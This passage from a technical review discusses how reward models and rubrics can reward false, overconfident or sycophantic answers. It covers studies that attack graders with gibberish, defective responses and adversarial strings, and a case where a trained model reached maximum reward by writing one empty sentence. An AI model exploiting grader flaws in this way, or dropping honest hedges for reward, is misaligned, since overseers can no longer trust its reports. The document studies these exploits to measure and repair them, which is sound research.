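Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how a response's stated confidence affects the reward it receives. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They appended a high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence score to each response and explained the scale in the prompt. When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even for the worse responses. When the better response carried the low score and the worse one the high score, the models ranked the worse response first much more often than they had without confidence scores.

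To test whether this preference makes trained models overconfident, Leng and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model to favour high confidence only on better responses. They trained Llama 3 (8B) on the same prompts against the original reward model and the corrected one. With the corrected reward model, calibration error fell from 0.096 to 0.027 on a set of science questions and from 0.222 to 0.121 on common-sense questions, while accuracy changed by less than a point. On school mathematics problems that the model had to answer without written reasoning, the error stayed above 0.8 with either reward model.

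Newer reward models have the same preference. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on about 27,000 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. They compared answers stated directly with the same answers prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". In a separate test, they took questions on which the reward model had ranked the right answer first and added a wrong suggestion from the user.

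| Reward model | Prefers the hedged version of a wrong answer (range over datasets) | Loss of accuracy when the right answer is hedged | Prefers the user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 27–39% | 9 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 23 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 23 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27 points | 31% |

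Accuracy here is how often the right answer outscores a wrong one. Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, yet it had the second-largest drop in accuracy when the right answer was hedged.

These results are evidence of a gain from misreporting. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version higher for nearly every right answer and for 99% of wrong ones. An unsure model would therefore gain by dropping the hedge at almost any level of confidence. The size of the gain is unknown, because Fein and colleagues report how often one version outscores the other but not by how many points. Whether hedging raises or lowers the score can also vary between datasets. AllenAI-Llama-8B usually penalized hedging, but on one set of questions with very plausible wrong options, it scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

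Fixed edits find only the misreports that the analyst thinks of testing. Fein and colleagues removed the hedging penalty by deleting the direction in each reward model's internal activations that separates hedged from direct answers. The average loss of accuracy from hedging fell from 23 points to about zero, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. But a similar correction for user suggestions couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. A reward model could therefore pass the hedging test and still reward agreement with a user's mistake.

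### Sampling true and false answers

A broader search has a language model write many answers to a question with a known solution, sorts them into true and false, and compares their scores. Fein and colleagues had Llama 3.1 (8B) attempt each of a set of school mathematics problems 100 times, then picked one right and one wrong solution of similar length. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the right one higher 81% of the time. When they had the right solution rewritten at two to three times the length, with the same result, and compared it with the same wrong solution, the rate fell to 56%. For the older DeBERTa model, it rose from 50% to 84%. Whether a false answer scores higher can thus depend on which true answer it is compared with, which is why the definition of the gain uses the highest-scoring truthful text.

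Many studies compare average rewards instead. For example, some measure the difference between the mean reward for answers that agree with a user and the mean reward for answers that correct the user. But training increasingly favours the highest-scoring answers, which may be false even when true answers score higher on average.

Best-of-N selection gives some idea of how often this happens. When Fein and colleagues drew 64 answers to each mathematics problem and kept the one with the highest score, that answer was right 62% of the time and wrong 38% of the time, on average across the five reward models. The 38% overstates how often a misreport would be profitable, because on some problems all 64 answers may have been wrong.

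To estimate the gain from misreporting with such samples, an analyst would need equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem nine times out of ten, 64 attempts contain only about 6 wrong answers, and the estimated gain would be too small.

### Letting the reward guide the search

Sampling is inefficient because few answers come close to the highest possible score. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) instead use the reward model to steer a language model as it writes. To find bad answers that score well, they started with a model that tends to write the kind of response annotators reject, and steered it towards higher scores while keeping the text fluent. They counted an answer as a failure of the reward model if it outscored the response that annotators had preferred, and used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check that the bad answers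 were still bad. The same method in reverse produced good answers with low scores.

They tested this on reward models they had trained on two datasets about helpful and harmless behaviour. The guided search found good answers with low scores more effectively than either random changes to the text or prompts based on a list of attributes. It had no clear advantage in finding bad answers with high scores, which are the ones that matter for the gain. A truthful text with a low score doesn't create a gain if another truthful text scores well.

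"Bad" in these datasets mostly means harmful, and a harmful answer can be true. To find misreports, an analyst would have to start with a language model that writes false answers and check their truth instead of their harmfulness. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) comes closer. It trains a generator to write wrong solution steps that a reward model will accept as right. A separate program checks whether each step is wrong by comparing it with a reference solution. The generator loses a point whenever its step is correct, so the training never searches for the truthful step with the highest score.

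### Attacking and repairing written rubrics

Some developers replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. The reward is the fraction of criteria that a response meets. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a response to a question about France correctly names Paris as the capital but places it in Asia. The rubric covers only the name of the capital, so the response earns full reward.

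Their method, RubricArmor, looks for such responses before training. In each round, an attacker writes a response meant to satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect. The attack counts only if the grader gives it full reward and a separate judge confirms that the defect is present and substantially lowers the response's quality. Another agent then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted if the attack no longer earns full reward and a reviewer finds that it preserves the other valid criteria. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

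Yang and colleagues measured a rubric's quality by how often it gave the better of two responses the higher reward. Averaged over nine test sets, this rate rose from 70.1% for rubrics that a language model wrote directly to 77.1% after the attacks and repairs. The rate was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, without writing a response. It was 72.8% when the attacker wrote responses that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate defect, and no judge checked them. The attack therefore seems to need both a written response and a deliberate defect that a judge checks.

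Accuracy rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off, which Yang and colleagues interpret as convergence. It might also mean that this attacker could not find any new attacks. The judge is separate from the grader, but it runs on the same language model as the attacker and the repair agent, so it may miss some of the same defects they do. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can carry over into the revised rubric.

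A successful attack on a rubric doesn't establish a gain from misreporting. The false response gets full reward, which is the highest possible, but a true response that names Paris and places it in Europe gets it too. The maximum gain is therefore zero. The rubric's flaw is that it doesn't penalize the false claim. A false response scores higher than every true one only if some criterion rewards the falsehood itself or penalizes the truth.

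### Training a language model against the reward

The strongest searches use the score as a training signal, so each attempt improves the next. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained language models this way with no penalty for drift. A fixed transformation turned each model's output into meaningless text before the reward model scored it. They trained on 10,000 prompts and tested on 100 others, with eight responses to each. For comparison, GPT-5 wrote one ordinary answer to each test prompt.

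| Text | Mean score from Skywork-Llama-8B | Outscores the GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random text | −3.4 | 0% |
| Trained attack, first version | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Trained attack, second version | 43.8 | 100% |

Both versions also succeeded against Skywork-Qwen-8B, with mean scores of 16.9 and 14.8 against 8.1 for GPT-5's answers.

The second version shows how much the result depends on search effort. Before training, its responses averaged −18.2, and about 1% outscored GPT-5's answers. Training raised the average by 62 points, although the reward model and the transformation stayed the same. An analyst who stopped before training would have wrongly concluded that the reward model reliably rejects nonsense. In the first version, the score also depended on length, which would be easy to miss. Responses cut to seven-eighths of their length or less scored below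 GPT-5's average, while complete ones scored nearly twice that average.

Zhang and colleagues measured exploitability, meaning how highly a reward model can score a text that people would reject. This differs from the gain from misreporting, because gibberish makes no claim and so cannot misreport anything. GPT-5's answers were also produced without a search, and a search of the same strength might find truthful texts that score much higher.

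A reward model can be very exploitable without giving any reason to lie. Suppose it adds 5 points to any answer that ends with a certain phrase. A true answer worth 2 points scores 7, and a false one worth 1 point scores 6. A model trained on this reward will learn to add the phrase, but it still does better by telling the truth. Conversely, a reward model might score a popular misconception half a point above the correct answer. Both answers would be fluent, sensible and of similar length, so a search for outputs that look obviously wrong would miss this gain from misreporting.

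The difference remains even when attacks are limited to readable text. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Bukharin and others, that trains a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and others don't. Disagreement between the reward models suggests that one of the scores is wrong, but it doesn't establish that the response is false. The method would also miss a falsehood that all the reward models score highly.

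### A search that measures the gain

The definition of the gain implies a procedure for estimating it. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a reward model favours the false answer that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. Many people believe it is, so annotators may have preferred answers that said so. The analyst first confirms that the language model believes the wall isn't visible.

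The analyst then decides which misreports to allow, for example any answer that states or implies that the wall is visible. The same language model writes N true answers and N false ones, with the same instructions about style and length. If the analyst uses the reward to guide the search for false answers, they must guide the search for true ones in the same way and with the same number of reward evaluations.

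Next, a person or a separate program reads each text without seeing its score and decides which claim it makes. That claim determines whether the text counts as true or false, regardless of the instruction that produced it. Suppose the highest-scoring attempt at a false answer gets 6.2 points by praising the question and describing the wall's history, without saying whether the wall is visible. The analyst discards it because it isn't one of the allowed misreports. The reward model can't do this check, because the error that gives a false answer a high score may also make the model label that answer as true.

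The last step is to rescore the best text from each side on fresh prompts, which here could be 20 new wordings of the same question. Part of a text's score may come from the question's particular wording, and a search through a thousand texts tends to select texts that benefited by chance. If the search involves training a language model, the final test also needs new questions. When the reward comes from a language model whose scores vary between runs, rescoring also removes the luck in those scores.

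With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| Texts on each side (N) | Best true answer | Best false answer | Gain on the original wording | Gain on fresh wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average text) | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 2.8 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Comparing average scores would miss the incentive to misreport here, because the average false answer scores one point below the average true one. The scores of the false answers vary more, and with 100 texts on each side the best false answer outscores the best true one. With 1,000 on each side, the gain from misreporting is 1 point on the original wording and 0.7 on fresh wordings. With a drift penalty weight of τ = 0.5, a gain of 0.7 multiplies the odds of the false text against the true one by about 4 in the exact solution.

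Two shortcuts would have inflated the measured gain at N = 1,000. Comparing the best false answer with one average true answer gives a gain of 2.9 points, nearly three times the gain from searching equally hard for both. Keeping text that never answers the question gives a gain of 2.3 points.

The analyst should plot the gain against N instead of reporting only the last figure. In this example the gain is still rising at 1,000 texts, so a larger search would probably find a larger gain. How far such a curve can fall short of the true maximum is a separate problem.

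One question is not enough to judge a reward model, so the analyst would repeat the procedure on several hundred and report the average, the high percentiles and the largest gain found. The analyst would also need separate curves for false claims, omissions and overstated confidence. To test the procedure itself, the analyst can run it on a reward known to favour the truth, such as an exact check against the right answer. If it finds a gain there, the truth check is faulty.

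### How close existing studies come

No published study appears to have run this whole procedure on a reward model. Papers on incentive compatibility for language models mostly design a new reward and prove something about it, or study behaviour. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) treats each model's answer as private information that the model can report honestly or deceptively. It scores models by comparing their answers with one another, and proves that honest answers are the best policy under its assumptions. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* proves a limit on what a source can gain by misreporting a large enough share of its claims, and this limit shrinks exponentially as the number of claims grows. Neither paper searches an existing reward model for profitable misreports. The test by Yang and Yeung measures how a model's answers change under pressure and does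 not involve a reward.

In the closest experiment, *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics written by language models. It used 169 tasks in which the supplied documents cannot support the conclusion that the user demands, so an honest answer has to explain the problem. Each task has a certificate that lists what an honest answer must and must not claim, and the model that writes the rubric never sees this certificate. Another language model reads the rubric and writes an answer intended to score as highly as possible. The attack succeeds if a separate model finds that this answer violates the certificate and it scores at least as high as a prepared honest answer.

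Attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which of eleven models had written the rubrics. On 45 harder tasks, the range was 36% to 98%. When Qin and colleagues instead used rubrics based on the certificates, none of the attacks on those 45 tasks succeeded, which suggests that a grader can avoid rewarding dishonesty on these tasks.

In one task, a user demands a single figure for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials testing whether it prevents infection, and only very weak evidence on hospital patients. One criterion in the rubric gave full marks for an answer of 0.0%, as if the lack of trials meant that the drug had no effect. An attack giving this figure scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

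The gain in this case may be smaller than the 64-point difference, because nobody searched for a better honest answer. But the rubric awards 30 points for a precise percentage without hedging, and an honest answer can't earn these because no percentage follows from the documents. If the grader applies the rubric as written, the best honest answer scores at most 70, so the gain is between 30 and 64 points.

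The measured success rate also depends on which model checks the attacks against the certificates. When Qin and colleagues changed only this model and kept the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, the success rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini and GPT also flagged every attack that Claude flagged, but the study doesn't establish which checker was most accurate, and an audit found that some of the prepared honest answers omitted things their certificates required. Results also vary between rubrics written by the same model. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 harder tasks, the attack defeated some but not all of the rubrics for 27 tasks.

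| Study | Known truth | Equal search for truthful texts | Separate check on content | Fresh prompts | Scores at several budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues, hedging test | Yes | Same edit for right and wrong answers | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | No, mostly harmfulness | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | No, a model judges quality | No | Yes | No | No |
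| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qin and colleagues | Yes, from the documents | No, one prepared answer | Yes | No | No |

A full measurement could use Qin and colleagues' tasks as its questions and their certificates to check whether answers are true. Researchers would still have to search for high-scoring honest answers as hard as they search for attacks, and record the difference in points at each budget. They would also need a more reliable checker, because the choice among three current models as checker can more than double the success rate.

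## How far a search can fall short of the maximum

A search returns the most profitable misreport it tried, and a better one may exist. In an auction with known rules, an analyst can calculate exactly what each misreport gains, so the largest gain found is a lower bound on the maximum. Auctions run by neural networks show how far below the maximum that bound can be, because researchers have searched the same auctions in several ways and, in the smallest ones, can compare the result with a check of every possible bid.

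### How RegretNet searches for misreports

Dütting and colleagues call their neural auction RegretNet. Its two networks both take every bidder's bid for every item as input. One network gives the probability that each bidder receives each item. The other sets each bidder's payment as a fraction, between 0 and 1, of what she bid for the items she is likely to receive. A truthful bidder therefore never expects to pay more than the items are worth to her.

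Training raises the seller's revenue and penalizes regret, defined here as the expected ex-post gain from misreporting. No formula gives this gain, so the program has to search for it. It starts from some misreport and calculates how the bidder's reward would change if each of her bids rose slightly. It then moves all the bids a small step in the direction that raises the reward, and repeats. This method, called gradient ascent, may stop at a misreport that is better than any close to it but not the best overall, or it may run out of time while the reward is still rising.

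In training, RegretNet takes 25 such steps before each update to the auction. For each of 10,000 sets of bidders' values, the final test starts from 1,000 random misreports, takes 2,000 steps from each, and keeps the best result. Dütting and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not reach the best solution. They prove a limit on how far the average regret in a sample can differ from the average over all cases. But the proof assumes that the analyst knows the best misreport in each sampled case, so it doesn't cover misreports that the search missed.

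Later designs changed the search. *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game* (Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg, 2020) introduced ALGnet, in which a second network learns to predict the best misreport during training, so the program doesn't have to start a new search for every case. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) introduced RegretFormer, which lets the designer limit regret to a chosen share of revenue. Each RegretFormer search takes 50 steps in training and 1,000 in testing.

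### Four neural auctions searched again

You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, tested these three auctions and a fourth, CITransNet, which also uses background information about the bidders and items. Each came with its own search settings:

| Auction | Random starts | Steps from each start | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 |
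| ALGnet | 300 | 300 | 0.001 |
| RegretFormer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| CITransNet | 100 | 200 | 0.001 |

They first swapped the settings between RegretNet, ALGnet and RegretFormer, in auctions with three bidders and ten items. Each bidder's value for each item was between 0 and 1. The table gives the regret they found, in thousandths:

| Search settings taken from | Regret found in RegretNet | Regret found in ALGnet | Regret found in RegretFormer |
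|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1.62 | 4.78 | 10.59 |
| ALGnet | 0.40 | 1.56 | 144.02 |
| RegretFormer | 1.55 | 3.89 | 5.17 |

No search settings worked best for all three auctions. ALGnet's measured regret tripled under RegretNet's settings, and RegretFormer's rose 28-fold under ALGnet's. In RegretNet, a search with ALGnet's settings found only a quarter of the regret found with RegretNet's own. A larger search also doesn't make up for an unsuitable step size. A search with RegretNet's settings takes 22 times as many steps in total as one with ALGnet's, but it found less than a tenth as much regret in RegretFormer.

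You et al. then built a search with better starting points. For each item, it tries 1,000 evenly spaced bids while the bidder's other bids stay truthful, and records the best one. Gradient ascent then starts from the combination of all these best bids, and from each of them separately with the other bids truthful, which makes 11 starts for ten items. For RegretFormer, they added 240 more starts, using random bids and noisy versions of the combined best bids and of the truthful bids.

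| Auction | Bidders | Items | Regret with original search (thousandths) | Regret with guided search (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 3 | 10 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| RegretNet | 5 | 10 | 4.72 | 5.25 |
| ALGnet | 3 | 10 | 1.56 | 4.73 |
| ALGnet | 5 | 10 | 2.48 | 5.19 |
| CITransNet | 2 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| CITransNet | 3 | 10 | 0.24 | 4.82 |
| RegretFormer, regret limit 0.1% of revenue | 2 | 2 | 0.59 | 21.65 |
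| RegretFormer, regret limit 0.01% of revenue | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 18.31 |
| RegretFormer, regret limit 0.1% of revenue | 3 | 10 | 5.17 | 365.80 |

The last figure, 365.8 thousandths, is more than a third of the highest value a bidder could place on an item. RegretNet's estimate didn't change with three bidders and rose by about a tenth with five, so its computationally intensive original search was fairly reliable.

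Errors of this size can reverse a comparison. With three bidders and ten items, RegretNet and ALGnet earn almost the same revenue, and the original searches made ALGnet look slightly closer to incentive compatible. The guided search found nearly three times as much regret for ALGnet as for RegretNet.

The largest errors may arise partly because training removes the profitable misreports that its own weak search can find but leaves most of the others. In RegretFormer for two bidders and two items, tightening the limit tenfold reduced the regret that the original search found from 0.59 to 0.04, but the guided search still found 18.31, down from 21.65. A reward model or rubric could have the same problem if developers repair it against a single attacker.

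### A check that the auction passed

Ivanov and colleagues checked whether RegretFormer earned more revenue than its rivals only because it was worse at finding misreports. They first took the misreports found for one auction and tried them on another. With three bidders and ten items, RegretFormer's own misreports gave a regret of 0.00222, while those from RegretNet and another design, EquivariantNet, each gave 0.00178. They also trained the other two designs to imitate RegretFormer and searched the imitations for misreports. They found no sign in either check that they had seriously underestimated the regret.

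All these searches used a step size of 0.1, so they may have shared a weakness. In You and colleagues' tests, it was the step size of 0.001 that first revealed a regret of 144 thousandths. (They may have tested a somewhat different auction, since the original search found 5.17 thousandths in their version and 1.79 in the main results that Ivanov and colleagues published.)

The check did expose a failure elsewhere. When Ivanov and colleagues trained EquivariantNet on auctions of various sizes, misreports from the other two designs earned more than its own. Finding a more profitable misreport proves that the original search fell short of the maximum, but agreement between similar searches is only weak evidence that they reached it.

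### What more computing time buys

You and colleagues also varied the number of starts and steps in the search on ALGnet. These are some of their results for three bidders and ten items, in thousandths:

| Steps from each start | 300 starts | 1,000 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 300 | 1.56 | 2.59 |
| 500 | 3.89 | 4.46 |
| 1,000 | 4.63 | 4.77 |
| 2,000 | 4.67 | 4.78 |

An analyst who took 100 steps and increased only the number of starts would see the estimate level off at 0.17, which is less than a twentieth of the regret that longer runs find. The leveling off would make the search look nearly complete.

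With five bidders and ten items, a 3-hour search found a regret of 0.00015, and a 217-hour search found 0.00524. The guided search found 0.00525 in 1.2 hours because it used better starting points, which saved more than 99% of the computing time of the 217-hour search.

A much faster check can prove that an estimate is too low. A bidder can misreport the value of just one item, so the maximum gain from misreporting must be at least as large as the best single-item gain. For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, You and colleagues calculated an average single-item gain of 2.17 thousandths in about five minutes. The original search had reported only 1.56 for all misreports, so its estimate was too low. With five bidders, the check barely detected the error, giving a single-item gain of 2.49 against the reported 2.48, although the guided search found more than twice as much.

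Adding up the best gains for each item gives another quick estimate. For ALGnet with two bidders and two items, this sum is 0.77 thousandths, close to the exact regret of 0.72. With three bidders and ten items it is 6.28, well above the 4.73 from the guided search. You and colleagues point out that the sum can also be too low, so it is not an upper bound. Suppose an auction gives a bidder a discount of 1 only if she lowers her bids on both of two items. The sum is then zero, because she gains nothing by lowering either bid alone, even though she would gain 1 by lowering both.

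The exact figure of 0.72 comes from trying every combination of bids on a grid with steps of 0.001. Two items require about a million combinations for each bidder in each case, and ten items would require about 10³⁰. You and colleagues therefore report exact values only for ALGnet with two items, where the original search was almost right:

| Bidders (two items each) | Original search (thousandths) | Every bid on the grid (thousandths) | Time to try every bid |
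|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 10.5 hours |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 25.5 hours |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 86 hours |

So a search can be accurate on small problems and miss most of the regret on larger ones. A search can also fail on a small problem. With two bidders and two items, the original search on RegretFormer missed nearly all the regret.

For the larger auctions, the best available figures also come from searches. Every gain they found is real, so the original estimates were too low. The true regret may be higher still, and only a proven upper bound could rule that out.

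### Picking the best of many noisy estimates

Noise causes a search to overstate the maximum gain instead. Suppose an analyst tests 100 misreports, each with a true gain of zero, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 100 estimates will average about 0.25. An analyst who reports that estimate as the maximum gain will make the reward appear to encourage lying when it does not.

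Testing more misreports increases the overestimate. The highest estimate averages about 0.32 for 1,000 worthless misreports and 0.39 for 10,000. A curve of estimated gain against search budget can therefore keep rising even when no misreport yields a gain.

The analyst can correct this error by choosing the best misreport on one set of data and measuring its gain on another. The luck that raised its first score doesn't carry over, so the second measurement of a misreport with no true gain averages zero. This works only if the analyst settles on one misreport before the second measurement, because rescoring the ten best and reporting the highest new score would bring back some of the error.

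Rescoring doesn't correct for misreports that the search missed or failed to recognize. Suppose one of the 100 misreports gains 0.3 and the other 99 gain nothing. With the same noise, the one that gains 0.3 gets the highest estimate only about two-thirds of the time. The highest estimate averages about 0.32, slightly above the true maximum, while the rescored gain averages about 0.2, because a third of the time the analyst rescores a misreport that gains nothing. The rescored gain is an unbiased estimate of what the chosen misreport gains, so on average it can't exceed the maximum.

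The regret figures for neural auctions don't have this upward bias, because the auction's rules give the exact reward from each misreport in each case, and the averaging comes after the search. The bias does affect estimates of ex-interim regret, which pick the highest of many sample averages, and estimates that use rewards from a language model whose scores vary between runs.

A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the second set of data must consist of new prompts.

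### Attacks that failed on new problems

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran such a test on three process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They searched for a string of up to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to eight problems from a mathematics competition. They then added the string to solutions to eight problems from the following year's competition.

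On the new problems, the string for the smallest reward model tripled its average score. The string for a larger model from the same developer raised the score only slightly, and the string for the third model, from a different developer, lowered it slightly. An analyst who measured only the first eight problems could not have known which strings would work on other problems.

Eight problems are too few to measure small effects. The third model's average score for solutions without any added string was 0.66 on the first set and 0.29 on the second, a much larger difference than the string made on the new problems.

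The third model's results also show how a failed search can mislead. Even on the original eight problems, the best 100-token string left the score below that of the unedited solutions. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that this model resists such attacks. But when they trained a language model against the same reward, the average score reached its maximum of 1 within 100 training steps, while the share of correct answers fell to zero. The language model had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which contained no wrong steps for the reward model to detect.

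Much of the disagreement between the two methods may arise because the search could only insert text into a flawed solution, while the trained model could leave out the solution altogether. Since the sentence makes no mathematical claim, its high score isn't a gain from misreporting. The experiment shows only that when one method fails to raise the score, another may still succeed.

### From bids to text

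For text, an analyst can try every answer only if the answers are very short. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Depending on the model, there were about 128,000 or 256,000 such answers. With the smaller vocabulary, there are about 16 billion two-token answers, which would take six months to score at 1,000 a second, and three-token answers would take about 66,000 years.

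To find longer answers with high scores, Christian and colleagues used a search that replaces tokens one at a time, guided by the reward model's gradients. The score it reached depended on the starting text. When asked for the best thing ever, the search reached 9.68 from a row of x's and 9.34 from a sensible sentence. For the worst thing ever, the sensible sentence led to the higher score, 7.67 against 7.52. On each question, the lower-scoring search fell short of the maximum, and the other may have too.

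These results support the view that searches of text can miss the maximum, but they don't show by how much a search for false answers would miss it. The shortfalls of 3-fold, 20-fold or 400-fold come from auctions, and applying them to reward models would be guesswork. Searches of text may do worse than searches of auctions because the space of answers is far larger and words are discrete, so a search can't move smoothly from one answer to a slightly better one. Unlike neural auctions, though, reward models aren't usually trained to defeat a particular search, so a weak search may find more of the flaws in an ordinary reward model than it found in RegretFormer.

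When the answers are text, the search for true answers can also fall short. Suppose the best false answer found scores 4.0 and the best true one 3.5, for an apparent gain of 0.5. If a longer search found a false answer scoring 4.5 and a true one scoring 5.0, the gain would disappear. Without a known maximum for the true answers, the estimate is not a lower bound on the maximum gain, even if the scores have no noise.

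An analyst can at least test the search on factual questions with one-token answers, by scoring every true and false answer and checking whether the search finds the highest-scoring answer of each kind. Failing this test would disqualify the search, but passing it would be less conclusive, as ALGnet's two-item auctions show.

### Warning signs

The clearest sign that a search has failed is that it finds a smaller gain than one the analyst already knows is available. Text allows a check like the single-item check for auctions. If deleting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" raises the score of an unsure model's answer by 2 points, a search for overconfident answers should find a gain of at least 2 over that hedged answer. Before comparing true and false answers, the analyst can also check that the search over true answers finds one that scores at least as high as the best ordinary true answer,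 and likewise for false answers.

Another sign that a search has fallen short is an estimate that still rises with the budget, if the rise remains after rescoring on fresh prompts. The analyst should vary each part of the budget separately, including the number of starts, the number of steps and the step size. For text, the parts are the number of answers sampled, the rounds of revision and the instructions to the model that writes the answers. A flat curve for one part is not enough to establish that the search has reached the maximum, as ALGnet's search showed when it took only 100 steps.

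A search has also fallen short if another method finds a larger gain within the same set of misreports. The methods should differ in more than their random starts, and a fair comparison needs equal budgets. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) examines searches in which a language model repeatedly revises its best attempts at problems in mathematics and system optimization. Sampling independent attempts often did as well with a fraction of the tokens. When an elaborate search finds a larger gain than simple sampling, a larger budget may therefore be the reason.

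Finally, the analyst can plant a misreport and see whether the search finds it. For example, a program could add 5 points to the reward whenever an answer claims that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and mentions an astronaut. If the search doesn't find this combination, it could also miss a natural flaw of the same kind. Planting 20 different misreports gives a rough detection rate, which applies only to flaws about as hard to find as the planted ones.

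In a related experiment, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted a bias in an AI judge towards certain words, formats, tones or self-praise, then trained language models against the judge's scores on two datasets. In two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, the models did not learn to exploit the bias. The researchers suspect that these models rarely produced the favoured behaviour and would have needed many more training steps to discover it. In the other six combinations, the time taken to discover the bias varied considerably.

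Sampling can miss rare misreports too. If a model writes a certain kind of false answer once in 10,000 attempts, a search that samples 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance of finding it. The planted misreports should therefore include rare ones. Known flaws can also be used to test a search. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose and refine guesses about what a reward model wrongly favours. The method found both known biases and new ones, which is better evidence that the search works than new discoveries alone.

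## Upper bounds that come with a proof

Proving an upper limit on the maximum gain requires an argument that covers every possible misreport, including those nobody tried. A search cannot provide this proof, even if it finds every planted misreport. Researchers call a proved upper limit a *certificate*. They have found ways to certify auctions with simple rules and small neural auctions, and have designed a reward for language models with a limit built in. Nobody appears to have certified an existing reward model.

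### Sampling with a finite set of misreports

Balcan and colleagues use a sample of rival bidders' values to estimate the ex-interim maximum gain from misreporting, checking only a finite set of pairs of true values and misreports. The estimate can be too low because the sample is unrepresentative or because the finite set omits the best pair, and they prove an upper bound on each error.

For the sampling error, suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, and that the analyst has N samples and n bidders to check. Except with probability δ, the true maximum exceeds the largest sample average over all pairs by at most

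2√((2d/N) × ln(eN/d)) + 2√(ln(2n/δ)/(2N)).

The *pseudo-dimension* d measures how complex the rewards are. If we fix a bidder's value and bid, her reward becomes a function of her rivals' values. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of samples that can each be given a threshold reward so that these functions produce every combination of results above and below the thresholds. On such samples, some pair of value and bid can always look good by luck alone. Balcan and colleagues prove that d is 2 for a first-price auction of one item.

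With d = 10, one bidder and 95% confidence, the limit is about 0.28 for 10,000 samples and 0.03 for a million. An analyst who measures a gain of 0.05 with 10,000 samples can therefore conclude only that the maximum gain is at most 0.33. For the first-price auction, where d = 2, the limits are about 0.15 and 0.02.

These figures assume that the analyst has found the best pair for the sample, although there are infinitely many pairs to check. Balcan and colleagues offer two ways to choose a finite set of pairs, which they call a *cover*. The greedy method lists each pair's gains on all N samples. It picks any pair and discards every other pair whose gains differ from that pair's by at most a chosen tolerance on average. It repeats this with the remaining pairs until none are left. Every discarded pair is close to a chosen one, so the largest average gain in the cover is within the tolerance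 of the largest over all pairs.

This works for any mechanism, but the cover can be enormous. The theorem limits its size to (8eN/(td))^(2d) pairs, where t is the tolerance. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 10²⁴ pairs when d is 2 and 10¹⁰⁷ when d is 10. The actual cover may be much smaller, but each step still has to find a pair that is not yet close to any chosen pair, which may be hard.

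The other method uses an evenly spaced grid of values and bids. It is easy to carry out but can miss a gain that lies between grid points. In the earlier first-price example, the rival bids 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and a bidder with value 1 can gain about 0.3. On a grid with steps of 0.25, the best bid is 0.5, which gains 0.25. Suppose all four rival bids lie between 0.775 and 0.85 instead. Bidding just above 0.85 always wins and gains about 0.15. On the grid, a bid of 0.75 always loses and a bid of 1 wins but earns nothing, so the analyst would find no gain.

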